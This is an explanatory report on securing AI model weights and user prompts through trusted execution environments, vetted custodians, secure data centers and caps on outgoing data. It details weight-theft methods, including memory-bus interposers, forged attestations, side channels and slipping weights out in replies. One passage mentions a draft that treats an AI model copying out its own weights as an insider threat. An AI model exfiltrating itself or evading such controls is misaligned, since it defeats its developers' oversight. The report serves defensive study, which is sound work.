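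The draft describes two possible defenses. The chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Or developers could merge operations into larger units and verify that these units don't leak data, alone or in combination. The draft leaves open whether such checks are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability.

Today's hardware also falls short of the draft's requirement that AI chips protect their own memory even when the rest of the machine is compromised. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checking depend on a TEE in the main processor. Chip companies need years to add such features, so the draft advises developers to negotiate with them while new chips are still being designed.

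#### Trusting fewer people, and checking them more

Thiergart and colleagues still expect some people to handle the weights, so they divide staff into five sensitivity levels. Employees at the lowest level have ordinary corporate access and sign a standard confidentiality agreement. Custodians of the weights are at the highest level, and they accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on their work after they leave. Custodians and their references are also interviewed, and the custodians are screened again every 13 months.

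Any operation on the weights would need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian. The developer could enforce this cryptographically by splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone. Only custodians could enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones would not be allowed inside.

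Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that a private company cannot investigate its employees the way a government investigates people for a security clearance, and that the attacker at SL5 may have the resources of a major intelligence service. They leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough or whether developers will need government help. They also question how much employee monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois.

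This uncertainty matters more for weights than for a single customer's prompts. If two custodians work together, or an intelligence service controls both, the approval rule gives no protection. The fixed software and physical barriers would then have to stop people who know them well.

The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy out its own weights as a distinct kind of insider. Many of the same barriers would apply, but the draft leaves specific measures for later versions.

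### RAND's secure inference data centers

Restricting staff is much easier when the machines do only one job. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run trained models. The facilities are meant to protect the weights, the algorithms and the data that users send, even from the most advanced state attackers.

The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts. Data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, connect parts where information needs to flow one way. An employee cannot send weights out through a diode that only brings data in, even with full control of the software at both ends. But the model has to return its answers, so the facility also needs an outgoing path.

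Where the separated parts have to communicate, RAND wants formally verified protocols. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has specified properties, rather than testing it on a limited number of cases. It works best on small, simple systems, and RAND proposes minimal, purpose-built features, with formal methods for the components that most need to be trustworthy. A proof covers only the specified properties, so it doesn't rule out an attack that the designers failed to describe.

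Fixed software and limited physical access also leave staff few occasions to log in, repair a program or attach a device. In the four-way table at the start of this section, fixed software mainly constrains the employee who approves new programs. It makes the service harder to improve, because every useful update could introduce malicious code.

Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a slide deck that Steve Comer of RAND co-presented in March. They started from the losses that an AI data center has to prevent, listed the steps in its work, and repeatedly cut the steps it could do without. Their resulting design has custom machines, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and minimal staff on site. The service would run intermittently, and its users would have to tolerate delays. Comer and Young concluded that adding security controls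 to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

These restrictions would make the facilities poorly suited to running a public chatbot. RAND accepts that the restrictions limit general use and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

RAND says that such facilities "can be implemented today using proven technologies", whereas in its 2024 report it judged SL5 to be impossible at the time. The two judgments are compatible because RAND was especially pessimistic in 2024 about defending internet-connected systems with off-the-shelf products, and the new proposal gives up ordinary connectivity and general-purpose equipment. RAND's next recommended step is detailed design and prototyping, so its claim has not yet been tested in a working facility.

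RAND designed these facilities for trained models, so the weights have to come from another site. Diodes and proofs at the inference site would not stop an employee from copying the weights at the training site. Fixed software also would not suit researchers who need to keep changing the model. A developer would have to secure training separately and then move the weights between sites without exposing them.

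Data centers for training AI models lack a settled security standard of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* looks for gaps in existing standards when applied to data centers that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It is meant as an initial contribution and deliberately leaves out more complicated arrangements, such as shared ownership and inference.

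### The controls Anthropic reports using

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more modest controls that the company already uses. Under these controls, an employee who needs access to model weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. Access expires automatically after a limited time.

Requiring a physical key and a second person's time-limited approval makes a stolen login much less useful. It also reduces the number of people with standing access and gives the security team fewer sessions to watch. It would be less effective against a trusted researcher with a convincing reason for access, who could copy the weights while the approval was valid. Preliminary limits on outgoing data are meant to make such copying slower and easier to notice.

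For repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic also requires extra review of some changes, cryptographically signed submissions, and named teams responsible for the most important code. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Employees' computers run only approved programs. These measures make it harder for one person to slip malicious code into a build, although a signature shows who submitted the code but doesn't show that it is safe.

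Anthropic also requires outside companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, protection against their own insiders, and approval before anyone deploys a model. These controls depend on the host enforcing them, whereas a TEE can keep the host out by technical means.

Anthropic requires a second person to approve access to the weights, but it does not say whether changing a key-release policy needs the same approval. If it doesn't, a cloud administrator like the one in the Amazon example might avoid the rule. Anthropic also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its continuing tasks, so some staff or systems were still outside the normal controls in May 2025.

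Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its promise, so it did not claim that these measures would stop every employee. The two-person rule is still worth having against such insiders.

### Excluding the whole developer

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model might keep its weights "not directly accessible even to the model owner itself" from the start of training. No one on the staff could then hand the weights over, so an attacker would gain little by bribing or threatening them.

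Training inside a TEE is necessary to keep weights from the developer's own staff, but it isn't enough, because a company that can sign any program can sign one that outputs the weights. Excluding the whole company would require giving someone outside it a hardware-enforced veto over new software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the other parties to be able to audit the program, but they don't describe such a veto. In Thiergart and colleagues' draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility.

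The table separates designs that shut out a host from those that restrict individual employees of the developer. "Specified" means a document sets out how the protection should work or what it must achieve, and "proposed" means the main design work is still to be done.

| Design | Excludes the host? | Excludes individual staff at the developer? | Excludes the whole developer? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
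| NVIDIA's reference architecture | Yes, except for physical attacks and side channels | No, staff may control the keys, policy and software | No | Built, with a validated implementation |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, key service in the host's cloud | No, the host could bypass the policy | No, a policy editor can decrypt | No | Specified |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, key service on the developer's machine | Yes, if the TEE holds | No, the machine's administrators remain | No | Specified |
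| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, key service inside the TEE | Yes, if the TEE holds | Partly, but not from plaintext copies or control over new software | No | Specified in outline |
| Training and encryption inside a TEE | Yes, in principle | Yes, if no one person can approve new software | Only with an outside veto over new software | Proposed, without a detailed design |
| RAND's SL5 benchmark of 2024 | Yes, as a goal | Largely, through supervised access and keys that nobody can recover | No | Specified, but judged impossible in 2024 |
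| Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft | Yes, but it needs better chips | Largely, unless custodians collude | No | Specified as a preliminary draft |
| RAND's secure inference data centers | Largely, through restricted access and connections | At the inference site, but not at the training site | No, the developer trains the model elsewhere | Proposed, awaiting detailed design and a prototype |
| Anthropic's two-person approval and related controls | No, hosts apply equivalent controls themselves | Partly, with sophisticated insiders out of scope | No | Built and in use by May 2025 |

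## What one compromised machine gives away

Most designs that keep weights from a host work only as long as the TEE does. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) broke the TEEs of recent Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of a comparable setup at around $170,000.

A thief who defeats the protection on one machine may get the prompts that pass through it, but also the whole model.

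### Attacks on the memory bus

The memory encryption in server processors is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the connection between the processor and its memory can't decrypt the data but can see when a value repeats. If they know what calculation the program is running, they may be able to work out its secrets from the repeats.

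Chuang and colleagues watched the connection with an interposer, a small circuit board they built to fit between a memory module and its socket. They also controlled the machine's operating system, which let them route the data they wanted through that module. A host has both physical access to its own servers and control of their operating systems.

The attack needed to record only one signing operation to recover a key that Intel's TEEs use to authenticate their attestations. Chuang and colleagues could use this key to sign an attestation for any software on any computer. The key came from a machine that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", its status for fully trusted machines, so a verifier that rejects outdated machines would still have accepted the forged attestation.

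NVIDIA's GPU protection failed as a result, because it relies on the processor's TEE to attest to the machine around the GPU. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. This did not require extracting a key from the GPU.

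AMD's newest processors have a feature that stops a malicious hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's memory, even in encrypted form. It doesn't stop someone who taps the memory bus, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that way from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine.

Two related attacks on older DDR4 memory had appeared a few weeks earlier. WireTap, described in SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, came from the same two universities, Georgia Tech and Purdue. The other, Battering RAM, came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham.

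| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Method | Processors affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Watches encrypted traffic | Intel, with SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory | Intel, with SGX, and AMD, with SEV |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Watches encrypted traffic | Intel, with SGX and TDX, and AMD, with SEV-SNP |

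The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity, the assurance that nobody has tampered with the memory. TEE.fail matters most for protecting weights because it works against DDR5, the memory in current servers, and TDX, which protects the confidential virtual machines that work with NVIDIA's GPUs.

### The manufacturers' replies

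Neither Intel nor AMD treated the attack as a flaw it had to fix, because both consider physical attacks of this type out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates this position, which the company already held, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason AMD plans no mitigations.

The security writer Bruce Schneier disagreed, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's buildings and wants protection from hackers or other customers' software, but it is little comfort to a developer if the cloud company itself might steal the weights. Chuang and colleagues found that manufacturers designed server TEEs for data centers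 where the operator provides physical security, but that in practice many applications use them specifically to avoid trusting the operator.

Current chips will stay vulnerable because, as Intel told the researchers, it cannot change their memory encryption with a microcode update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because their encryption varied with every write. Those chips supported at most 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, and Intel gave up the stronger method to reach a terabyte. A developer with terabytes of weights needs that larger capacity, and nobody has yet shown how to combine it with the stronger encryption without a large loss of speed.

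#### Attacks without an interposer

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. The attackers run their own code on the chip's built-in security processor and read out a root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD's exclusion of physical attacks does not cover it. A host could also carry out the attack without sending a technician to the server, so there would be fewer witnesses.

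Other research gathers hints about a protected program rather than extracting its keys. TDXRay lets a host trace which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses, down to individual cache lines, the small blocks in which processors fetch data. In its response, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD said the techniques were known, documented and not covered by the promises it makes for its own chips.

Claimed breaks vary in seriousness. In March 2026, a researcher reported extracting an important SGX key from a Gemini Lake chip. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had physical access to the test machines, which lacked current fixes and had a recommended setting switched off. A verifier that checks for updates could reject such a machine, whereas TEE.fail worked on machines that pass verification.

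### Recovering weights from a running model

A thief without a key can try to infer the weights from side channels, the traces a computation leaves in timing, memory use or electromagnetic signals. Researchers have done this with small models, but it becomes much harder as models grow.

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) exploited the same deterministic encryption that TEE.fail later used. The researchers recorded, partly in simulation, which values repeated in encrypted memory while a neural network ran. A second network, trained on the researchers' own models, turned each recording into weights for a substitute model. Most substitutes did the original's job with 77 to 97% accuracy, although their weights were not copies of the original's.

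Park, Kong and colleagues note in *DNN Latency Sequencing* (2026) that a microcode patch can block the software method behind this attack. The patch would not stop someone with access to the memory bus. Yuan and colleagues had already warned that such access could extend the attack to any TEE with deterministic encryption.

Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, recovered the actual weights of a small network inside SGX. The network used an exponential function whose code takes a different path when its input exceeds about 88.72. A hostile operating system can't see the input, but it can tell which path the program took. Suppose that a neuron multiplies the attacker's input by a hidden weight, and the path changes when the attacker enters 3.2164. The weight is then:

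88.72 ÷ 3.2164 ≈ 27.58

With several inputs and a constant term, the attacker must take more of these measurements and solve a set of linear equations. About 20 runs per weight gave an average error below 1%. At that rate, recovering the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters would take 160 billion runs, and the method works less well on some layers than on others.

Park and colleagues timed individual instructions inside SGX to recover a network's architecture, such as the number and types of its layers. They identified 94 to 97% of the architectural details on average, depending on the software library. A thief could use this attack to learn how the model is built, but not to get the weights.

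*Kraken* (2026) studies electromagnetic signals instead, and reports that those from a language model running on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, can still be observed in the far field, beyond the chip's immediate surroundings. This was a proof of concept that information leaks. *Kraken* acknowledges that extraction is hard because models have billions or trillions of weights, but adds that an attacker may need only some of them.

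#### Partly shielded models

One attack does work on large language models, but against a weaker kind of protection. Some designs for customers' devices keep a small secret in the processor's TEE and run most of the computation on an unprotected GPU, which receives only scrambled weights. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, found a mathematical flaw in several of these designs.

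In these designs, the TEE hides a piece of data *a* from the GPU by adding a random mask *m*. Leaving out the scrambling, the GPU multiplies the sum by the weights *W*, and the TEE then subtracts the effect of the mask:

(a + m)W − mW = aW

To do this, the TEE has to know mW. If it used a fresh mask each time, it would have to do the same large multiplication it was trying to hand over. In one test, fresh masks raised the wait for the first token from 3.6 to 187 seconds. Designers therefore build every mask from a small fixed set of vectors, for example ten, whose products with W they have calculated in advance.

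All the masks then lie in a space with only ten dimensions, while the data has thousands. An attacker who collects slightly more than ten masks can identify that space and filter it out, then use what remains to work out how the designers scrambled the weights. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes. At that speed, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours.

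*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) finds that frequently changing the keys that scramble a model can make the model easier to extract. These keys are different from the weight key in earlier sections, which decrypts a file.

| Work | Model attacked | What the attacker recovered | Does it reach frontier scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Small image and stock-price models, with up to ten classes of image | Working substitutes | No |
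| Spielman and colleagues | A network with 11 inputs | All 1,200 first-layer parameters and some deeper ones | No |
| Park and colleagues | Small networks, including LeNet and VGG-7 | The architecture only | No |
| *Kraken* | A language model on one consumer GPU | Evidence that information leaks | No |
| Saini and colleagues | Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters | The secrets that unlock the weights | In simulation, for partly shielded models only |

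Saini and colleagues assumed a perfect TEE. Their attack depends on watching what the TEE sends to an unprotected GPU, so it does not apply to designs that put the whole GPU inside the protected boundary.

Stealing the weight key avoids the problem of scale. An attacker who uses a forged attestation to get the key from a key-release service can decrypt the whole file at once, whatever the model's size.

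### Ten thousand machines

Suppose a service runs on 10,000 machines, each with a full copy of the weights, and spreads users' requests across them evenly and at random. Each machine has a 0.01% chance of being compromised during the year, independently of the others. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published a measured rate.

On average, one machine in the fleet is compromised, and it handles one ten-thousandth of the traffic. The expected share of prompts exposed is therefore 0.01%. But the weights leak if even one machine fails, and the chance of that is:

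1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

| Machines with a full copy | Expected share of prompts exposed | Chance that the weights leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 99.3% |

Spreading users' requests across machines limits how many prompts one compromised machine can expose, but it does not protect the weights. Each machine added as the service grows gives a thief another chance to steal the same model, while the chance that a given prompt leaks does not rise.

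The protection for prompts has limits too. A person who sends 1,000 requests to 1,000 different machines has a 9.5% chance of reaching at least one compromised machine. If a phone encrypts each request to several candidate machines, as Apple's does, one machine can decrypt a proportionally larger share of the traffic. Non-targetability still stops a thief from choosing whose prompts to read, but a thief who wants the weights can get them from any compromised machine.

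#### When no machine has the whole model

A very large model may not fit on one machine. Suppose that eight machines each hold a different eighth of the weights, so that the fleet contains 1,250 groups. A thief doesn't have to compromise one complete group, because the first eighth is the same in all of them. The thief needs at least one machine of each of the eight kinds, from anywhere in the fleet:

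(1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,250)^8 ≈ 0.000004%

With the weights split in two, the chance would still be about 15%. Splitting is therefore effective in this example, provided each machine can decrypt only its own part. In the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a single weight key can unlock the whole model, so a thief who has the encrypted file and extracts that key from one machine doesn't need the other seven. Stolen parts also don't expire, so a thief can keep collecting them for as long as the model is worth stealing.

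Splitting a model across eight machines increases the risk to prompts, because each request passes through all eight. If an intruder on any one of them could reconstruct the prompt from intermediate results, the share of prompts exposed could rise to about 0.08%.

#### When machines fail together

Real machines don't fail independently. They share chips, firmware and software, and a flaw in one is usually a flaw in all of them.

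| Assumption | Expected share of prompts exposed | Chance that the weights leak |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, 0.01% for each machine | 0.01% | 63.2% |
| One shared flaw, with a 0.01% chance of exposing every machine | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Independent failures, plus a 1% chance of a shared flaw | 1.01% | 63.6% |

If the risk to each machine stays the same, the weights are less likely to leak when machines fail together, because there are fewer separate chances to lose them. The expected loss of prompts doesn't change, but either all of them leak or none do. The last row is more realistic, because a common flaw adds to the other risks. The flaw increases the expected loss of prompts a hundredfold but hardly changes the risk to the weights, which were already likely to leak.

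#### When the thief forges the attestation

A forged attestation changes the risk most. A thief with the attestation key from one accepted processor, a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the key-release service can request the weight key directly. The thief doesn't have to break into a machine that is serving the model, so the size of the fleet no longer matters, and even a developer with a single server could lose the weights this way.

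Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a similar failure on Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps contract data private. All of its validators, the computers that run the network, held the same master key inside SGX. The researchers extracted a private key from one validator's TEE and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the entire network's confidential data. They could also have forged an attestation, but they did not need to. A weight key shared by every inference server has the same weakness.

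A forged machine can also deceive users' devices, but it can read only the prompts it receives, and an outsider would first have to get it into the service. A host that controls the routing could read many more prompts by sending all traffic to unprotected machines with forged attestations. Spreading requests at random would not prevent this. However, the host would have to keep up the deception to read each day's prompts, and an outside check on which chips were answering might expose it. Stealing the weights takes only one successful request for the key.

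### Guarded sites, listed chips and short-lived keys

Defenders of confidential computing reply that nobody relies on the chip alone. *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in tightly guarded data centers are much harder to attack with an interposer. An attestation doesn't show where the processor is, according to Flashbots, which develops infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain. Some services have therefore started checking that a machine is in a known cloud, or accepting only listed processors in places known to be secure. Apple's ledger of the Google Cloud hardware it uses serves a similar purpose.

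These checks work well against a stranger with a second-hand server. The stranger may extract a genuine attestation key at home, but a key-release service that accepts only listed chips will refuse the request. The stranger would then have to get past guards, cameras and other staff to reach a listed machine. The attack still needs less than $1,000 of equipment, but reaching the machine is harder than getting the equipment.

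Short-lived keys protect prompts better than weights. If each conversation has its own key, a thief who steals one can read only that conversation and must steal another key to read the next. If the weight key changes every day, a thief can still get all the weights with one day's key and that day's encrypted file. Changing the key only re-encrypts the same weights, so it doesn't protect a copy that someone has already decrypted. Frequent changes help mainly when an old key leaks to someone who didn't keep the matching file, and a host can easily keep it.

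These protections are much weaker when the host is the attacker. The host hires the guards, controls the cameras and decides when a server needs maintenance. Its machines are already on the list, so a key extracted from one of them passes the check. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organizations endorse machines to compensate for what the hardware can't prove, but an endorsement from the host gives little assurance to a developer who distrusts the host. The KU Leuven researchers say that attackers could get the access they need through data-center maintenance staff or government surveillance, and that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

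The measures can still stop one dishonest technician, who has to avoid colleagues and explain an opened server. They are useful against the company as a whole to the extent that someone outside it runs them, such as the developer's guards or an inspector who seals the machines and checks the seals.

If the host is hostile, the risk depends on whether the company decides to steal the weights, which was the question in the earlier dispute over cloud executives, and whether it succeeds on a machine of its choice. The 0.01% chance for each machine is also the wrong starting point here, because the machines no longer fail by accident. Whether the host has ten machines or 10,000 then makes little difference.

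The number of hosts does matter, especially for models on customers' premises. If a developer supplies a model to 100 customers, and each has an independent 1% chance of trying to extract the weights and succeeding, the chance that at least one extracts them is again about 63%.

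## Logs, outputs and limits on outgoing data

An attacker doesn't need to break a TEE if the program inside it releases the secret. A useful TEE has to send out replies, and it usually sends out logs, performance figures and crash reports too.

To protect prompts, the program should delete each request after answering it, as Apple's stateless design does, and keep users' words out of logs and crash reports. A developer protecting its weights needs to keep more records, including one of every key release, and needs an alarm for when a machine sends out more data than usual.

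### Which records conflict with deletion

| Record | For prompt privacy | For weight security | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of requests and replies | Delete quickly | Keep, to trace an attack that arrived in a prompt | Yes |
| Size and time of each user's requests | Hide or blur | Keep, to notice someone collecting unusual amounts of data | Partly |
| Total traffic from each machine | Harmless | Measure constantly | No |
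| Key releases | Harmless | Keep for years | No |
| Software versions | Keep | Keep | No |
| Crash reports that copy memory | Remove prompts | Remove weights and keys | No |

Suppose an attacker sends a crafted prompt that takes control of the inference program. The security team would want to read that prompt to find the flaw and to search for similar prompts on other machines. If the program has already deleted it, as the service promised, the team has only indirect evidence, such as a crash or a burst of traffic, and the investigation takes longer.

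Key-release records don't have this problem. A server normally gets its key before any user connects, so the record needs only the time, the machine, its measurements and the key it requested. The developer can compare the number of releases with the number of servers it started that day. An extra release may mean someone has forged an attestation. But if the host runs the key-release service, it could leave its own request out of the log.

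Software logs help protect both user prompts and model weights. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype for Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100, includes "tamper-proof and verifiable software logs" along with attestation of the processor and GPU.

Traffic totals are safe for users only if they stay totals, given NCC Group's warning to Google about people who upload unusually large documents.

### How long a theft takes

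Weights are so much larger than prompts that a limit on the rate of outgoing data affects them very differently. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, it leaves in:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10,000,000 bytes per second = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

| Data | Size | Time at 10 MB/s | Time at 100 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, one byte per parameter | 1 TB | 28 hours | 116 days |
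| Weights, compressed to half a byte per parameter | 500 GB | 14 hours | 58 days |
| A prompt | 4 kB | 0.0004 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| A 256-bit weight key | 32 bytes | 0.000003 seconds | 0.0003 seconds |

A cap on outgoing data protects weights because, at the lower rate, copying them would take almost four months, which gives a security team time to notice. It doesn't protect prompts, since one can be stolen before the team could notice.

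A cap on outgoing data doesn't protect the weight key. A hostile host that already stores the encrypted weights only has to get the 32-byte key out of the TEE to decrypt them. A cap works against thieves who have to move the whole weight file, such as an intruder on the developer's network or an employee copying weights to a machine elsewhere.

### Ways around a cap

Compression helps the thief, who may accept a slightly worse model in exchange for a smaller file. Using several connections also helps. If a limit of 100 kilobytes a second applies to each connection and the thief controls ten, the thief can send out a terabyte of weights in less than 12 days. The developer therefore has to limit the total rate across all connections, which requires knowing about every one of them.

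A busy service also has to send out a lot of legitimate data. If it sent 100 million replies a day, averaging 4 kilobytes each, it would send 400 gigabytes a day, or about 4.6 megabytes a second, so it could not run under a total cap of 100 kilobytes a second. A thief who hid pieces of the weights in 1% of the replies would move 4 gigabytes a day and finish in 250 days without raising the total.

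Limits on network traffic do not stop someone with access to the building from carrying out the data on a drive, and a terabyte fits on a single small one. Encryption makes a drive from an inference server useless without the key, but it does not protect a drive that holds a plaintext copy of the weights from training.

Whoever runs the network also has to enforce the cap on outgoing data. A developer can enforce it on its own systems, but a cloud company that wanted the weights could remove the cap from its own equipment.

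### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary" limits on data leaving the secure environments where it keeps weights. It called the control experimental. Security systems can block a transfer when the traffic is unusual. Anthropic expected to lower the limits enough over time that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for a thief who had compromised much of the rest of its systems.

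Neither account gives a rate, so outsiders can't tell whether a theft would take hours or months. The company said one immediate benefit of setting limits was that it had to find out how data was leaving its systems. It also said the limits were helping it prepare in case it eventually has to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic combines limits on outgoing data with central security logs, automatic alerts and honeypots, decoys that no honest employee has a reason to access. Its published examples of requirements for outside hosts include audit logging but not limits on outgoing data. The stated limits may therefore protect model weights better in Anthropic's own environments than in a partner's data center.

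### Looking for misuse without reading prompts

Developers of the most capable models try to catch users who are planning cyberattacks or building weapons, which normally requires examining prompts. A classifier inside a TEE can do this in place of a human reviewer. Meta does this with an "Output Guard TEE", according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. A model inside that TEE checks whether message summaries meet Meta's standards, and the text never has to leave protected memory.

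But checking one exchange at a time misses some of the worst cases. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so a detector needs stored data to connect them. Some of this misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers, which are hard to spot without a record of normal traffic. Anthropic therefore started keeping data for 30 days, beginning with Claude Fable 5. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode earlier agreements to keep nothing. Anthropic logs any human access to the data.

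Apple's and Meta's systems are poorly suited to this kind of detection because their relays and anonymous credentials prevent the company from linking one person's requests. Losing that detection matters little when the task is summarizing messages, but it matters more when the model can help someone break into a bank. Apple allows some fraud detection. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple's system passes along eight bits of undisclosed information when it issues a credential. Eight bits can sort users into at most 256 groups.

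OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to offer business customers a compromise in which prompts are stored but the developer's staff don't read them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of this data and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

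OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, a month earlier in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. The terms in OpenAI's developer documentation are more varied than this description suggests.

| Arrangement | Where the content stays | What the developer's staff may see |
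|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API by default | OpenAI's abuse logs, normally for up to 30 days | Logs that may include prompts and replies |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | Category and severity of alerts |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | No content, unless the law requires human review |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag | Flagged content |
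| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on | The customer's cloud account | No content, because review is automated |

OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to replace zero retention with one of the two retention arrangements for particular customers and models. It also keeps images for manual review if its scanner flags them as possible child sexual abuse material, even for customers with zero retention.

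Customer-held keys stop the developer's staff from opening the stored files. But the automated reviewer has to read the prompts unencrypted, and neither company said in its announcement that this happens inside a TEE. Unless it does, and the customer can check the attestation, the customer still has to trust the developer about what the reviewer does with the prompts.

Anthropic's system was also not yet fully available in late 2026. The company's support page, which already covers Fable 5.2, says that Anthropic's standard policies apply to commercial customers and that the new safeguards will roll out in phases starting in the fall.

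### OpenAI's plan for ChatGPT

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that the company was seriously considering encryption for ChatGPT. Encryption would probably start with temporary chats, but Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) reported that there was no timeline.

In November 2025, while fighting a demand in a copyright lawsuit for 20 million users' conversations, OpenAI put client-side encryption on its long-term roadmap (*Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy*, 2025). A user's device would encrypt messages so that even OpenAI could not read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers".

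Some machine would still have to decrypt the messages for the model, and *private ai clouds are the future of inference* interprets the plan as using a TEE. To allow human review, the approved program would then have to be designed to re-encrypt a conversation with a key that the reviewers hold when the classifier finds a serious threat. Whoever sets the classifier's categories and threshold would decide how much the reviewers can read, and the hardware would enforce that rule however broad it is.

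The post expresses doubt that OpenAI can strike a balance, because nothing obvious stops a company from widening the criteria. It proposes that such systems publish verifiable figures on how often they use the exception. These figures would show a sudden expansion, but not whether any particular disclosure was justified.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced client-side encryption for ordinary ChatGPT users. In October it introduced locked chats, which require a PIN to open. The lock hides a conversation from someone looking at the user's screen (Tronco, 2026, *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*), but it adds no end-to-end encryption and doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps the conversation.

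Business customers are closer to getting something like the original plan. On November 25, Altman announced a pilot of Private Inference with a small group of customers, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). The service runs alongside Private Safety Processing and processes prompts and replies in attested hardware meant to keep out OpenAI's own engineers. OpenAI still calls it an alpha version and has given no date for general release.

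In the abstract of the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that confidential computing can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Appeals are difficult because a customer who disputes an alert may have to reveal the prompts to prove that they were harmless. OpenAI lets the customer decide whether to reveal them.

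### What the program must not release

One system can keep both user prompts and model weights secret from the host, as long as the trusted execution environment (TEE) is not compromised. The same program can delete prompts, run a misuse classifier and load encrypted weights, while the key-release service stores its records elsewhere.

Protecting prompts and protecting weights interfere with each other when replies leave the TEE. The program encrypts each reply so that only the user can read it, so the developer's security team can't search replies for hidden pieces of the weights. If replies pass through a relay, the team may not know who receives them either. The team can still count bytes per machine and keys per server, but any check on the content has to happen inside the TEE, before encryption.

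A small, separate program in the TEE could help limit outgoing data by capping the length of each reply and refusing all other connections. A host that controls the network could not raise that cap without changing the measurement. Single-use credentials would also help, because the developer could restrict how many it issues to each account.

An auditor would then have to confirm that neither the weights nor the weight key can reach a reply, a log or an alert, and that one user's prompt can't reach a log or another user's reply. Short messages need as much attention as long ones, because a single alert can disclose that a particular customer asked about biological weapons. Stealing weights through alerts would be much harder. If an alert has 64 possible combinations of category and severity, it carries six bits, and a thief would need more than a trillion alerts to send out a terabyte of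 weights.

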